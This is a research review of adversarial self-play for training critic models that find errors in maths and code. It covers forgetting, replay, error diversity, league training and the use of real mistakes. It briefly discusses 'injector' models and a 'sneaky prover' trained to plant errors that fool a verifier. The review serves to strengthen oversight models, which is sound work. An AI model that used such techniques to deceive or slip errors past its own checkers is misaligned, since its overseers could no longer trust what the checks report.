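A critic trained with reinforcement learning may not need a pool. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, one task at a time. They measured how much accuracy the models lost on the other two tasks, a maths benchmark and two safety datasets. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, caused large losses. Reinforcement learning reached similar or better scores on the target task in most comparisons, with no noticeable loss elsewhere.

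They attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning text the model has just written. Supervised training on answers from the starting model didn't prevent forgetting, but refreshing those answers at the start of each epoch reduced it substantially.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports a compatible result. Models forgot more the further their answers on the new task moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. On science questions, two on-policy training methods reached the same score as two offline ones while moving the model much less from the original.

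Supervised training can do harm even when every example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this for a simple linear classifier. Training on correct demonstrations also fits the classifier to their incidental style, and this can shift the boundary between the classes.

Many critics, including that of Juneja and colleagues, are trained with reinforcement learning on verdicts they write themselves. On this evidence, they should forget less than critics trained to imitate written critiques. It is hard to say how much less, because the studies test a milder condition than adversarial training. Each model learns one fixed task and is then tested on other things, whereas an injector keeps changing and is rewarded for finding whatever the critic has forgotten. A one-point loss would be too small to distinguish from noise in a single-task study, but would add up to twenty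 points if repeated for twenty rounds. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* also assumes that the same classification rule holds across tasks, and leaves changing rules to future work.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes forget more than supervised training. Chen, Razin and colleagues built a toy model in which old and new knowledge are two peaks in a probability distribution. When the model could represent only one peak, the equivalent of reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old one than the equivalent of supervised training did (0.70 against 0.64 of the overlap). When it could represent two, the equivalent of supervised training lost 0.12 and that of reinforcement learning lost almost nothing. They argue that real language models resemble the second case. A critic that writes out its checks probably does too, since it can keep one way of checking sums and another of checking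 theorem conditions. This is less clear for a critic that outputs a single word.

Cai and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both trained their learners with on-policy reinforcement learning, and both learners did worse without their old examples. This is the strongest evidence against relying on reinforcement learning alone.

For a critic that does learn by imitation, replay looks necessary and seems to require little data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a series of tasks. In the worst case, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 points. Replaying the model's own outputs on old tasks cut the drop to 0.65 points with a replay budget of 10%, and to 2.29 with a budget of 1%. Across three models, this method led to 42 to 46% less forgetting than ordinary replay. A developer could apply it to a critic by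 storing the critic's successful critiques of old errors alongside the errors. The tasks in this study also did not adapt to the model, so a 1% budget may be too small for training against an injector that does.

### Replaying old errors only when the critic slips

If forgetting is mild, constant replay might waste training or limit the critic's improvement. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) tests replaying old material only when a model starts to forget it. Its method, TAR, trains small models to solve maths problems, not to find errors.

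They first show that reinforcement learning can lose correct solutions by chance. In a simulation with 300 possible responses, two groups of responses earned the same reward. In 92.4% of 900 runs, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that the model averaged less than one example of it per batch. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered over the next 200 steps. A model can't earn reward for an approach it no longer tries. A critic that stops writing out sums could likewise fail to start again, even if wrong sums later return.

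TAR stores up to three varied correct solutions per problem from the model as it was before training. For each stored solution, it averages the drop in the log-probability of each token since then. Call this average *b*. The weight on replaying the solution is

*g* = max(0, 1 − e^(−*b*)).

If the typical token is as likely as before, *b* is zero and there is no correction. If it is 10% less likely, *g* is 0.1. A second set of weights concentrates the correction on the tokens whose probability has fallen the most.

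With TAR, the models forgot only 0 to 4% of the original model's correct solutions, while ordinary reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting. A solution counts as forgotten when its full text becomes at least ten times less likely than before, so even a 0.8% drop per token is enough for a 300-token solution. A model can forget a solution in this sense and still solve the problem another way.

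The comparison with constant replay matters more for a critic.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 37.9% | 60.2% |
| With constant replay | 37.6% | 59.3% |
| With TAR | 41.2% | 61.1% |
| TAR without the weight *g* | 38.5% | 58.7% |

Constant replay preserved old solutions about as well as TAR, but the model learned less. Li and colleagues found that without *g* the model barely changed from its starting point, so it retained old solutions partly because it learned little that was new.

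For a critic, the equivalent of *g* could compare the current catch rate with its peak. In the example table, injector 1's errors would get a weight of 1 − 0.62/0.90, or 0.31, and injector 2's a weight of 0.11. The developer needs two held-out sets of errors, one to set these weights and one for the final test, because otherwise the test results would influence training.

I doubt that constant replay would hold back a critic trained with reinforcement learning as much as it held back these models.

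TAR's replay trains the model to imitate a stored text even when it already solves the problem. Replaying an old error to a critic works differently under GRPO, the algorithm that Cai, Yu and their colleagues use. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, so the critic learns as little from an error it always catches as from one it always misses. If a critic catches an error 98% of the time, it will catch it in all of eight attempts in 85% of replays, so most replays of that error won't change the critic. If its catch rate falls to 62%, about 98% of replays will include both catches and misses, which it can learn from. The main drawback of replaying mastered errors is therefore wasted computation.

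*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the view that training on old material does little harm. Its critic predicts what will follow from an agent's action and suggests improvements, and the training involves no adversary. Replacing half of each batch of fresh samples with stored ones gave similar results. On simulated retail customer service, for example, the agent's score went from 0.42 to 0.39 with a smaller model and from 0.56 to 0.58 with a larger one.

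They also found a kind of forgetting that no pool of old errors would prevent. The same model had to follow several prompts that it never trained on directly, and it gradually lost the ability to do so. Every run eventually collapsed to a score of zero. Penalizing drift from the original model prevented the collapse, but the longer training this allowed brought little improvement. A developer should also check that each saved critic still follows its instructions, since a critic that has stopped giving readable verdicts will appear to have forgotten all the earlier errors at once.

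### The missing comparison

No published study appears to train an error-finding critic with and without past injectors and report its catch rates by type of error. Kirchner and colleagues found that later verifiers were often harder to fool, but without a run on the latest prover alone. The experiment is not exotic. It needs at least these four versions of the critic, each with the same number of updates and the same amount of correct work:

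| Version | Source of the inserted errors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Latest-only | All from the current injector | Shows how much a critic forgets without help |
| Pool | Half current, half from past injectors in equal shares | Tests the standard remedy |
| Fixed easy set | Half current, half from the untrained injector | Tests whether any easy errors would do as well |
| Triggered replay | Current, plus past injectors whose catch rate has fallen | Tests whether constant replay is necessary |

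If the fixed easy set works as well as the pool, there is no need to save past injectors, so this version is worth testing even though a developer might be tempted to skip it.

The test is cleaner if all four critics first face the same recorded sequence of injectors, because any difference in *F* then comes from what the critics practised. If each critic trained its own injector from the start, the injectors would soon plant different errors and muddle the result. In a second stage, each critic trains against its own live injector, since a pool may also change what the injector learns to do. Every final critic then faces the injectors from all four runs and new injectors trained to beat that critic.

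One run of each version would not be enough. If *F* varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.06 (an invented figure), about four runs per version would usually reveal a difference of 0.14. Finding a difference of 0.05 would take about two dozen runs per version.

The final test should also include mistakes that people and models made without any injector. Training against a pool could reduce *F* to zero without changing the catch rate on those mistakes if the old injectors' errors were not much like them.

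## Keeping the range of errors wide

A critic can retain everything it learned in training and still miss a common mistake that no injector in the pool ever planted. If an injector keeps cycling among wrong sums, missing cases and misapplied theorems, the forgetting figure *F* can stay at zero even though the critic is never trained on solutions that answer the wrong question.

The injector's reward can lead it to produce a narrow range of errors. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* makes this argument about a model that sets problems for another. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the problem-setter can lengthen the numbers each time the solver improves. That keeps the difficulty where the reward is highest, so the problem-setter never needs a different kind of problem. An injector could likewise bury the same sign error in longer and longer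 algebra. A pool of its past versions would then produce only one kind of error, at varying levels of difficulty.

That argument is theoretical, but the same researchers saw a cruder kind of narrowing in practice. When they told their model just to insert bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Of the three sets of instructions they compared, this simple instruction produced the weakest bug fixer.

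### Measuring breadth

A developer measures breadth by sorting the valid errors into types and recording each type's share. Chen and colleagues' injector chooses from five types suited to mathematical work: logical errors, calculation errors, misunderstood conditions, wrong rules or formulas, and wrong approaches.

The entropy score that Yu and colleagues used for attacks turns the shares into one number. With *K* types, and a share *p*ₖ for type *k*,

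*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where a type with no errors adds nothing. The evenness score is *H* divided by its maximum, ln *K*. In the invented example below, injector 3 makes 5% calculation errors, 10% logical errors and 85% wrong-rule errors. These contribute 0.15, 0.23 and 0.14, so *H* is 0.52, and dividing by ln 5 (1.61) gives 0.32.

| Type of error | Injector 1 | Injector 2 | Injector 3 | Pool, equal shares | Natural errors | Catch rate on natural errors |
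|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 90% | 10% | 5% | 35% | 35% | 0.85 |
| Logic | 10% | 80% | 10% | 33% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Wrong rule or formula | 0% | 10% | 85% | 32% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Misunderstood conditions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Wrong approach | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0.40 |
| **Evenness** | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.93 | |

The pool's errors are spread about twice as evenly across types as the newest injector's, so keeping old injectors trains the critic on a wider range of errors. But a pool with only three of the five error types can't score above ln 3/ln 5, or 0.68, for evenness. More rounds won't raise that limit unless the injector produces a fourth type.

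The last two columns describe natural errors, meaning mistakes that people or models made while trying to get the answer right. The two types missing from the pool make up 30% of natural errors and 58% of the critic's misses. The pool's evenness alone would not reveal this, and perfect evenness isn't the goal, because natural errors aren't evenly spread either. The gap to look for is an error type that is common in ordinary work but absent from the pool.

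Finding rare error types takes a large sample. If a type makes up 1% of an injector's errors, a sample of 100 errors has a 37% chance of containing none of that type. With 300 errors, the chance falls to 5%.

Type labels can also hide repetition, because an injector might spread its errors evenly over all five types but use a single trick within each. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *R-Diverse*, which trains one model to write maths questions and another to solve them. In R-Zero, an earlier method of this kind, the question-writing model loses reward for repeating wording within a batch. That penalty fell during training, as intended, but repetition between rounds and repetition of the underlying reasoning both rose. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels use different words but the same algebra.

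Their remedy has a model translate each question into a short program with the story stripped out. An encoder turns the program into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists measures how alike the questions are. The question-writer then pays a penalty for resembling questions from earlier rounds:

*P* = ½ max(0, *s*ₘₐₓ − 0.5) + ½ max(0, *s*ₘₑₐₙ − 0.25),

where *s*ₘₐₓ is the similarity to the closest stored question and *s*ₘₑₐₙ is the average over all of them. A question with similarities of 0.8 and 0.35 loses 0.20. The most it can earn for being suitably difficult is 0.5, so this is a heavy penalty.

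With a 4-billion-parameter model, *R-Diverse* averaged 50.7 on seven maths benchmarks after three rounds and 52.6 after five. R-Zero scored 49.1 and typically stopped improving after three rounds. *R-Diverse*'s gains come from the penalty, the new similarity measure and replay of old questions together.

Li, He and colleagues take 30% of the solver's training questions from earlier rounds. Replaying old examples would matter for a critic too. A penalty on repeating old errors discourages the injector from returning to errors such as wrong sums, even when the critic has forgotten how to catch them, so the critic has to practice on stored errors.

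### The Self-Play Critic

Chen and colleagues tested their critic on natural errors after each round, which few projects of this kind have done. They began with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained one copy as the injector, using 13,000 examples of correct steps turned into incorrect ones. The injector picks one of the five error types, explains how it will make the error, and writes the altered step. They trained the other copy as the critic, using 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched human labels.

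Other models supplied correct solutions, and the injector altered one step in each. The game included an altered step only if the solver's success rate was at least 75% from the original step and zero from the altered one.

This rule rarely accepts a harmless change, but it may narrow the range of errors. Suppose the solver notices a certain kind of slip and recovers from it one time in five. It would fail all eight attempts only 17% of the time, so the rule would discard most slips of that kind, even though a critic should flag them.

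The critic gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for an incorrect verdict, and the injector's reward was the reverse. An alteration that failed the validity check counted as a loss for the injector. When the researchers left out those losses, the share of alterations that defeated the solver fell from 21.5% before this training to 12.1%.

ProcessBench is a set of solutions by 12 language models in which people marked the first wrong step. On a version with 1,700 correct steps and 1,700 incorrect ones, the critic's average score rose from 70.8% at round 0, before any games, to 76.8% after round one and 77.7% after round two. The round-one gain is clear, but the 0.9-point gain in round two is small enough to be chance.

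The researchers tried round two in two ways, each time training on the new games together with the data from round one. In the first, the round-one injector played the round-one critic and fooled it only 13.2% of the time. After training, the score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. In the second, the same injector played the round-zero critic and fooled it 32.5% of the time. This version produced the score of 77.7%.

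Both versions used data from both rounds, so the comparison can't show whether mixing rounds helps. It does show that old data wasn't enough to make training work when the injector and critic were unevenly matched. It also suggests a use for past critics, which a pool of injectors leaves out, because the injector can train better against an old critic than against the current one.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the critic overfitted and had little to learn from an opponent it nearly always beat. Their method of collecting data makes this plausible. The critic wrote four critiques of each altered step, and the most useful steps were those that drew both correct and incorrect verdicts. If every error were equally hard, 43% of steps would draw mixed verdicts at a miss rate of 13.2%, compared with 78% at a miss rate of 32.5%.

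The better result may be due as much to the match between the critic and its training data as to the balance of the game. In the successful version, training restarted from the round-zero critic, which had written the critiques in both rounds, so the critic was learning from its own verdicts. In the failed version, half the games involved a different critic, and the paper doesn't report which weights training started from.

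### Forgetting or a shifted threshold?

Two other tests score correct and incorrect steps separately. PRM800K contains human-labelled steps from language-model solutions to maths problems. DeltaBench contains steps from models that produce much longer reasoning than the models used in training.

| | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: errors caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: errors caught |
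|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| Round 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| Round 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

The average on DeltaBench rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, although the catch rate fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The false-alarm rate also fell, from 54.1% to 31.8%, so the critic had become less likely to flag anything. Without the false-alarm rate, the lower catch rate would look like forgetting.

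A rough calculation can separate the two effects. It assumes that the critic gives each step an internal suspicion score, that the scores for correct and incorrect steps follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the critic flags any step scoring above a threshold. On these assumptions, the round-two critic would catch about 74% of errors if it raised as many false alarms as the round-zero critic, which caught 64%. Rounds one and two are easier to compare because their false-alarm rates are almost the same. The catch rate rose by 3.5 points between them, which is about the margin of error for 771 incorrect steps. The drop looks like the result of a shifted threshold.

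In round one, training lowered the critic's threshold for flagging steps in PRM800K, where the reasoning is short, and raised it in DeltaBench, where the reasoning is long. A single threshold therefore can't explain all the results, and a developer who sets the threshold on one kind of work can't assume it suits another.

Chen and colleagues don't break down the catch rates by error type, so the critic could still have forgotten how to catch one type without the totals showing it. They also don't report how often the injector chose each of its five types, so it is unclear whether offering five choices kept the errors varied.

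### Injectors that start again

Every injector in a single lineage starts from the habits of the one before. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, avoids this with exploiters that often start again from scratch. Vinyals and colleagues gave the members of its league three roles:

- **Main agents** train against themselves and the rest of the league, and never restart. DeepMind entered these agents in games against people.
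- **Main exploiters** train to beat the current main agents. When one beats all of them in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and the exploiter restarts from its original weights.
- **League exploiters** train against every saved player, to find strategies that nobody in the league can beat. After saving a copy, each one has a 25% chance of restarting.

An exploiter can earn a place in the league with a strange strategy that works against just one opponent, even if the exploiter isn't good at the game in general. The main agents then have to learn to defend against that strategy.

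The researchers tested the roles in a simplified version of the game, with one map and one of the three playable races. They measured the main agents' strength with Elo, the rating system used in chess. "Relative population performance" measures how hard the league as a whole is to exploit.

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
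| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

In the league made up only of main agents, the agents already played half their games against past opponents, chosen by priority. That league was still very easy to exploit, which is the best evidence here that an agent's own history doesn't supply enough variety. But StarCraft strategies can beat one another in cycles, and errors in written work may not behave that way, so the benefit for critics could be smaller.

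A main exploiter for a critic would be a new injector that starts from the base model and trains against the current critic for a limited time. A league exploiter would earn reward for errors that every saved critic misses, which would direct it to gaps that no round has filled, such as the misunderstood conditions in the invented table. Both would need a strict validity check, because good critics don't flag harmless changes.

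Restarting an injector does not guarantee a new kind of error. Kirchner and colleagues restarted their sneaky prover from the same weights every round, and a model that starts from the same weights may learn the same tricks again. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) reports that exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses when the researchers gave them specific goals. An injector's goal could be to produce an error type that the pool lacks.

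### Several injectors at once

A developer can also train several injectors in parallel against the same critic. If each has a one-in-five chance of discovering that it can misread the question, the chance that at least one of five independent injectors discovers this is 67%. Five copies of one model trained with the same reward are far from independent, so the real chance would be lower.

Using different base models for the injectors should widen the range of errors. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) compared bugs from several sources, using an encoder that placed similar edits close together. Bugs from the same source tended to cluster. Those from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B more often misused software libraries, while those from gpt-oss-20b more often broke constraints or mishandled unusual inputs.

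Adding randomness is a weaker way to keep errors varied. Juneja and colleagues give their injector an entropy bonus, which rewards it for spreading probability over many possible outputs. The bonus applies to the text of the altered step, so an injector could earn it by phrasing the same sign error in many different ways.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced population-based training in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate. Despite its name, it isn't a method for running several injectors. Many copies of a model train in parallel with different settings. From time to time, each model in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of one in the top 20%, multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and resumes training. The settings can therefore change during a run.

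The researchers also applied the method to generative adversarial networks. With 45 pairs of networks, it tuned the generator's and discriminator's learning rates separately and raised a standard image-quality score from 6.45 to 6.89. Each generator still faced only its own discriminator, and when one pair copied another, it copied both networks.

So the population is a set of competing training runs, not a pool of opponents. It also loses variety over time because copies of stronger members overwrite weaker ones. When the researchers traced the models' ancestry in two experiments, they found that all the final models in each came from a single initial model. An injector that made unusual errors but fooled the critic less often would be among the first overwritten.

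The method could still help tune the training of a critic and an injector. Pairs should then survive based on how well the critic performs on natural errors at a fixed false-alarm rate. If injectors survive by fooling the critic, copying spreads whichever trick works best. The compute required is a serious obstacle, because Jaderberg and colleagues got unreliable results with populations of ten or fewer and needed 20 to 40 for consistent gains.

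### Quotas by error type

A quota is the easiest way to fill a known gap in the range of errors. The developer names the error type in the injector's prompt and decides how many errors of each type enter a batch, rather than letting the injector choose.

The reward then must not penalise the injector for producing the type of error it was asked for. Suppose it fools the critic with 40% of its wrong-rule errors but only 10% of its misread conditions. If training compares the rewards for both types directly, it favours wrong rules. GRPO avoids this when the prompt specifies the type, because it compares an attempt to misread a condition only with other attempts to misread that condition.

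The developer also has to check that the injector produced the type of error the prompt requested. The injector might describe its error as a misread condition when it only changed a number in the last line. A separate model can label the finished error without seeing the request, and people can check a sample of its labels. Some types will take more attempts than others. If only one in five attempts at a type produces a valid error, 40 errors of that type require about 200 attempts.

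Self-Play SWE-RL used a loose version of this idea. It randomly gave its injector one of two instructions: remove large pieces of code, or undo past changes recorded in the project's history. The combination produced a better fixer than removal alone, and both worked better than simply asking for bugs. The paper attributes the combination's advantage to more realistic and more varied bugs.

A developer can't set a quota for an error type they haven't thought of, so the "other" category deserves attention when they label natural errors. If that category grows, the list of types needs revising.

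### Training with real errors

Real mistakes can include types of error that neither the injector nor the developer would think of. Choi and colleagues tested this with a model that plants bugs in Python programs and repairs them. They trained a fixer rather than a critic, and measured how often its repaired programs passed all the tests.

Their model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, plays both roles. As the injector, it earns most when the fixer repairs a bug in 25 to 75% of attempts. The researchers tested the fixer on 127 programming tasks, each with a bug from four sources:

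- annotators who planted bugs in correct programs
- annotators who edited failed programs by a language model
- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, failing to solve the task
- gpt-oss-20b, failing to solve the task

Only the last two sources supply natural errors in the strict sense, because the annotators in the first two kept their programs wrong on purpose.

Ordinary self-play improved the fixer at first, but its performance later declined, most of all on the two sources that involved people. The injector's bugs kept getting harder, and the fixer kept getting better at repairing them. The researchers concluded that the planted bugs were becoming less realistic.

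They countered this with 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources and from tasks outside the test. Some of these replaced planted bugs in the fixer's training. They also gave the injector a small bonus when its edits resembled the reference bugs more than its recent edits had.

| Training | Average | Planted by people | Edited by people | Qwen errors | gpt-oss errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
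| None | 25.8% | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Fixer only, with reference bugs | 27.9% | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary self-play | 29.1% | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Self-play with both uses of reference bugs | 36.1% | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

Each source has 127 bugs, so one bug equals about 0.8 points. The full method therefore repaired about 16 more of the Qwen errors than ordinary self-play did, but only one or two more of the bugs that people planted. Most of the benefit was on errors that language models make naturally, which are probably the ones a critic will be given most often.

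Adding real bugs to the fixer's training did little by itself, raising the average from 29.1% to 29.5%. The similarity bonus alone raised it to 30.9%, and the two together raised it to 36.1%. This suggests that mixing a few real errors into a critic's training may not be enough while the injector keeps drifting.

The size of the gain is less certain than it looks in the table. When the researchers tested whether the injector and fixer should share weights, they reported that ordinary self-play with shared weights averaged 20.9%, not 29.1%, and they don't explain the difference. The full method scored 35.5% in that test, so it still did better. Giving the two roles separate weights didn't prevent the drift.

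The choice of reference bugs also affected what the fixer learned. A reference set of only human-made bugs gave the best score on planted bugs, 67.5%, but only 11.8% and 11.0% on the two kinds of language-model error. The mixed set had the best average score.

The results for each type of bug show where the range remained narrow. Compared with ordinary self-play, the full method raised the repair rate from 16% to 21% on logical errors and from 18% to 29% on misused libraries, but only from 9% to 12% on mishandled unusual cases. The repair rate for wrong values stayed at 36 or 37% under every kind of training, so training on planted or real bugs didn't measurably improve it.

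The similarity bonus can be combined with the *R-Diverse* penalty because they compare errors with different collections. A developer could reward an injector for producing errors that resemble real ones and penalise it for repeating its own past errors. However, the bonus compares each edit with only the five closest reference bugs, so an injector could earn it repeatedly by imitating one small group of real errors. The developer would therefore still need quotas by error type.

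### Errors made while trying to fix something

Collecting real errors takes work, but a training run produces some as a by-product. In Self-Play SWE-RL, one 32-billion-parameter model plants bugs in real software projects and tries to repair them. When a repair fails, the broken result becomes a new bug for the model to fix. Nobody planted this mistake, and it may combine the original bug with a misunderstanding of how to repair it. Self-Play SWE-RL stops after one round of this, because later failures are more likely to overlap with existing bugs.

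The fixer improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It beat a version trained on issues and tests prepared by people. No experiment removed the bugs made from failed repairs, so their share of the improvement is unknown.

In another experiment, researchers trained a fixer only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, after removing duplicates and any that the model couldn't solve. It did worse than the version that kept making new bugs. That version also learned from planting bugs, so the use of saved bugs may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about replacing a live injector with a file of old errors.

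A critic that suggests corrections could supply errors in the same way. If it proposes a faulty correction, the revised solution is new flawed work that nobody designed to deceive it. Tests confirm the failure if the solution is code. For maths, comparing final answers can show that the revised solution is wrong, but not which step is wrong, so someone or something still has to find the error before the critic can learn to locate it.
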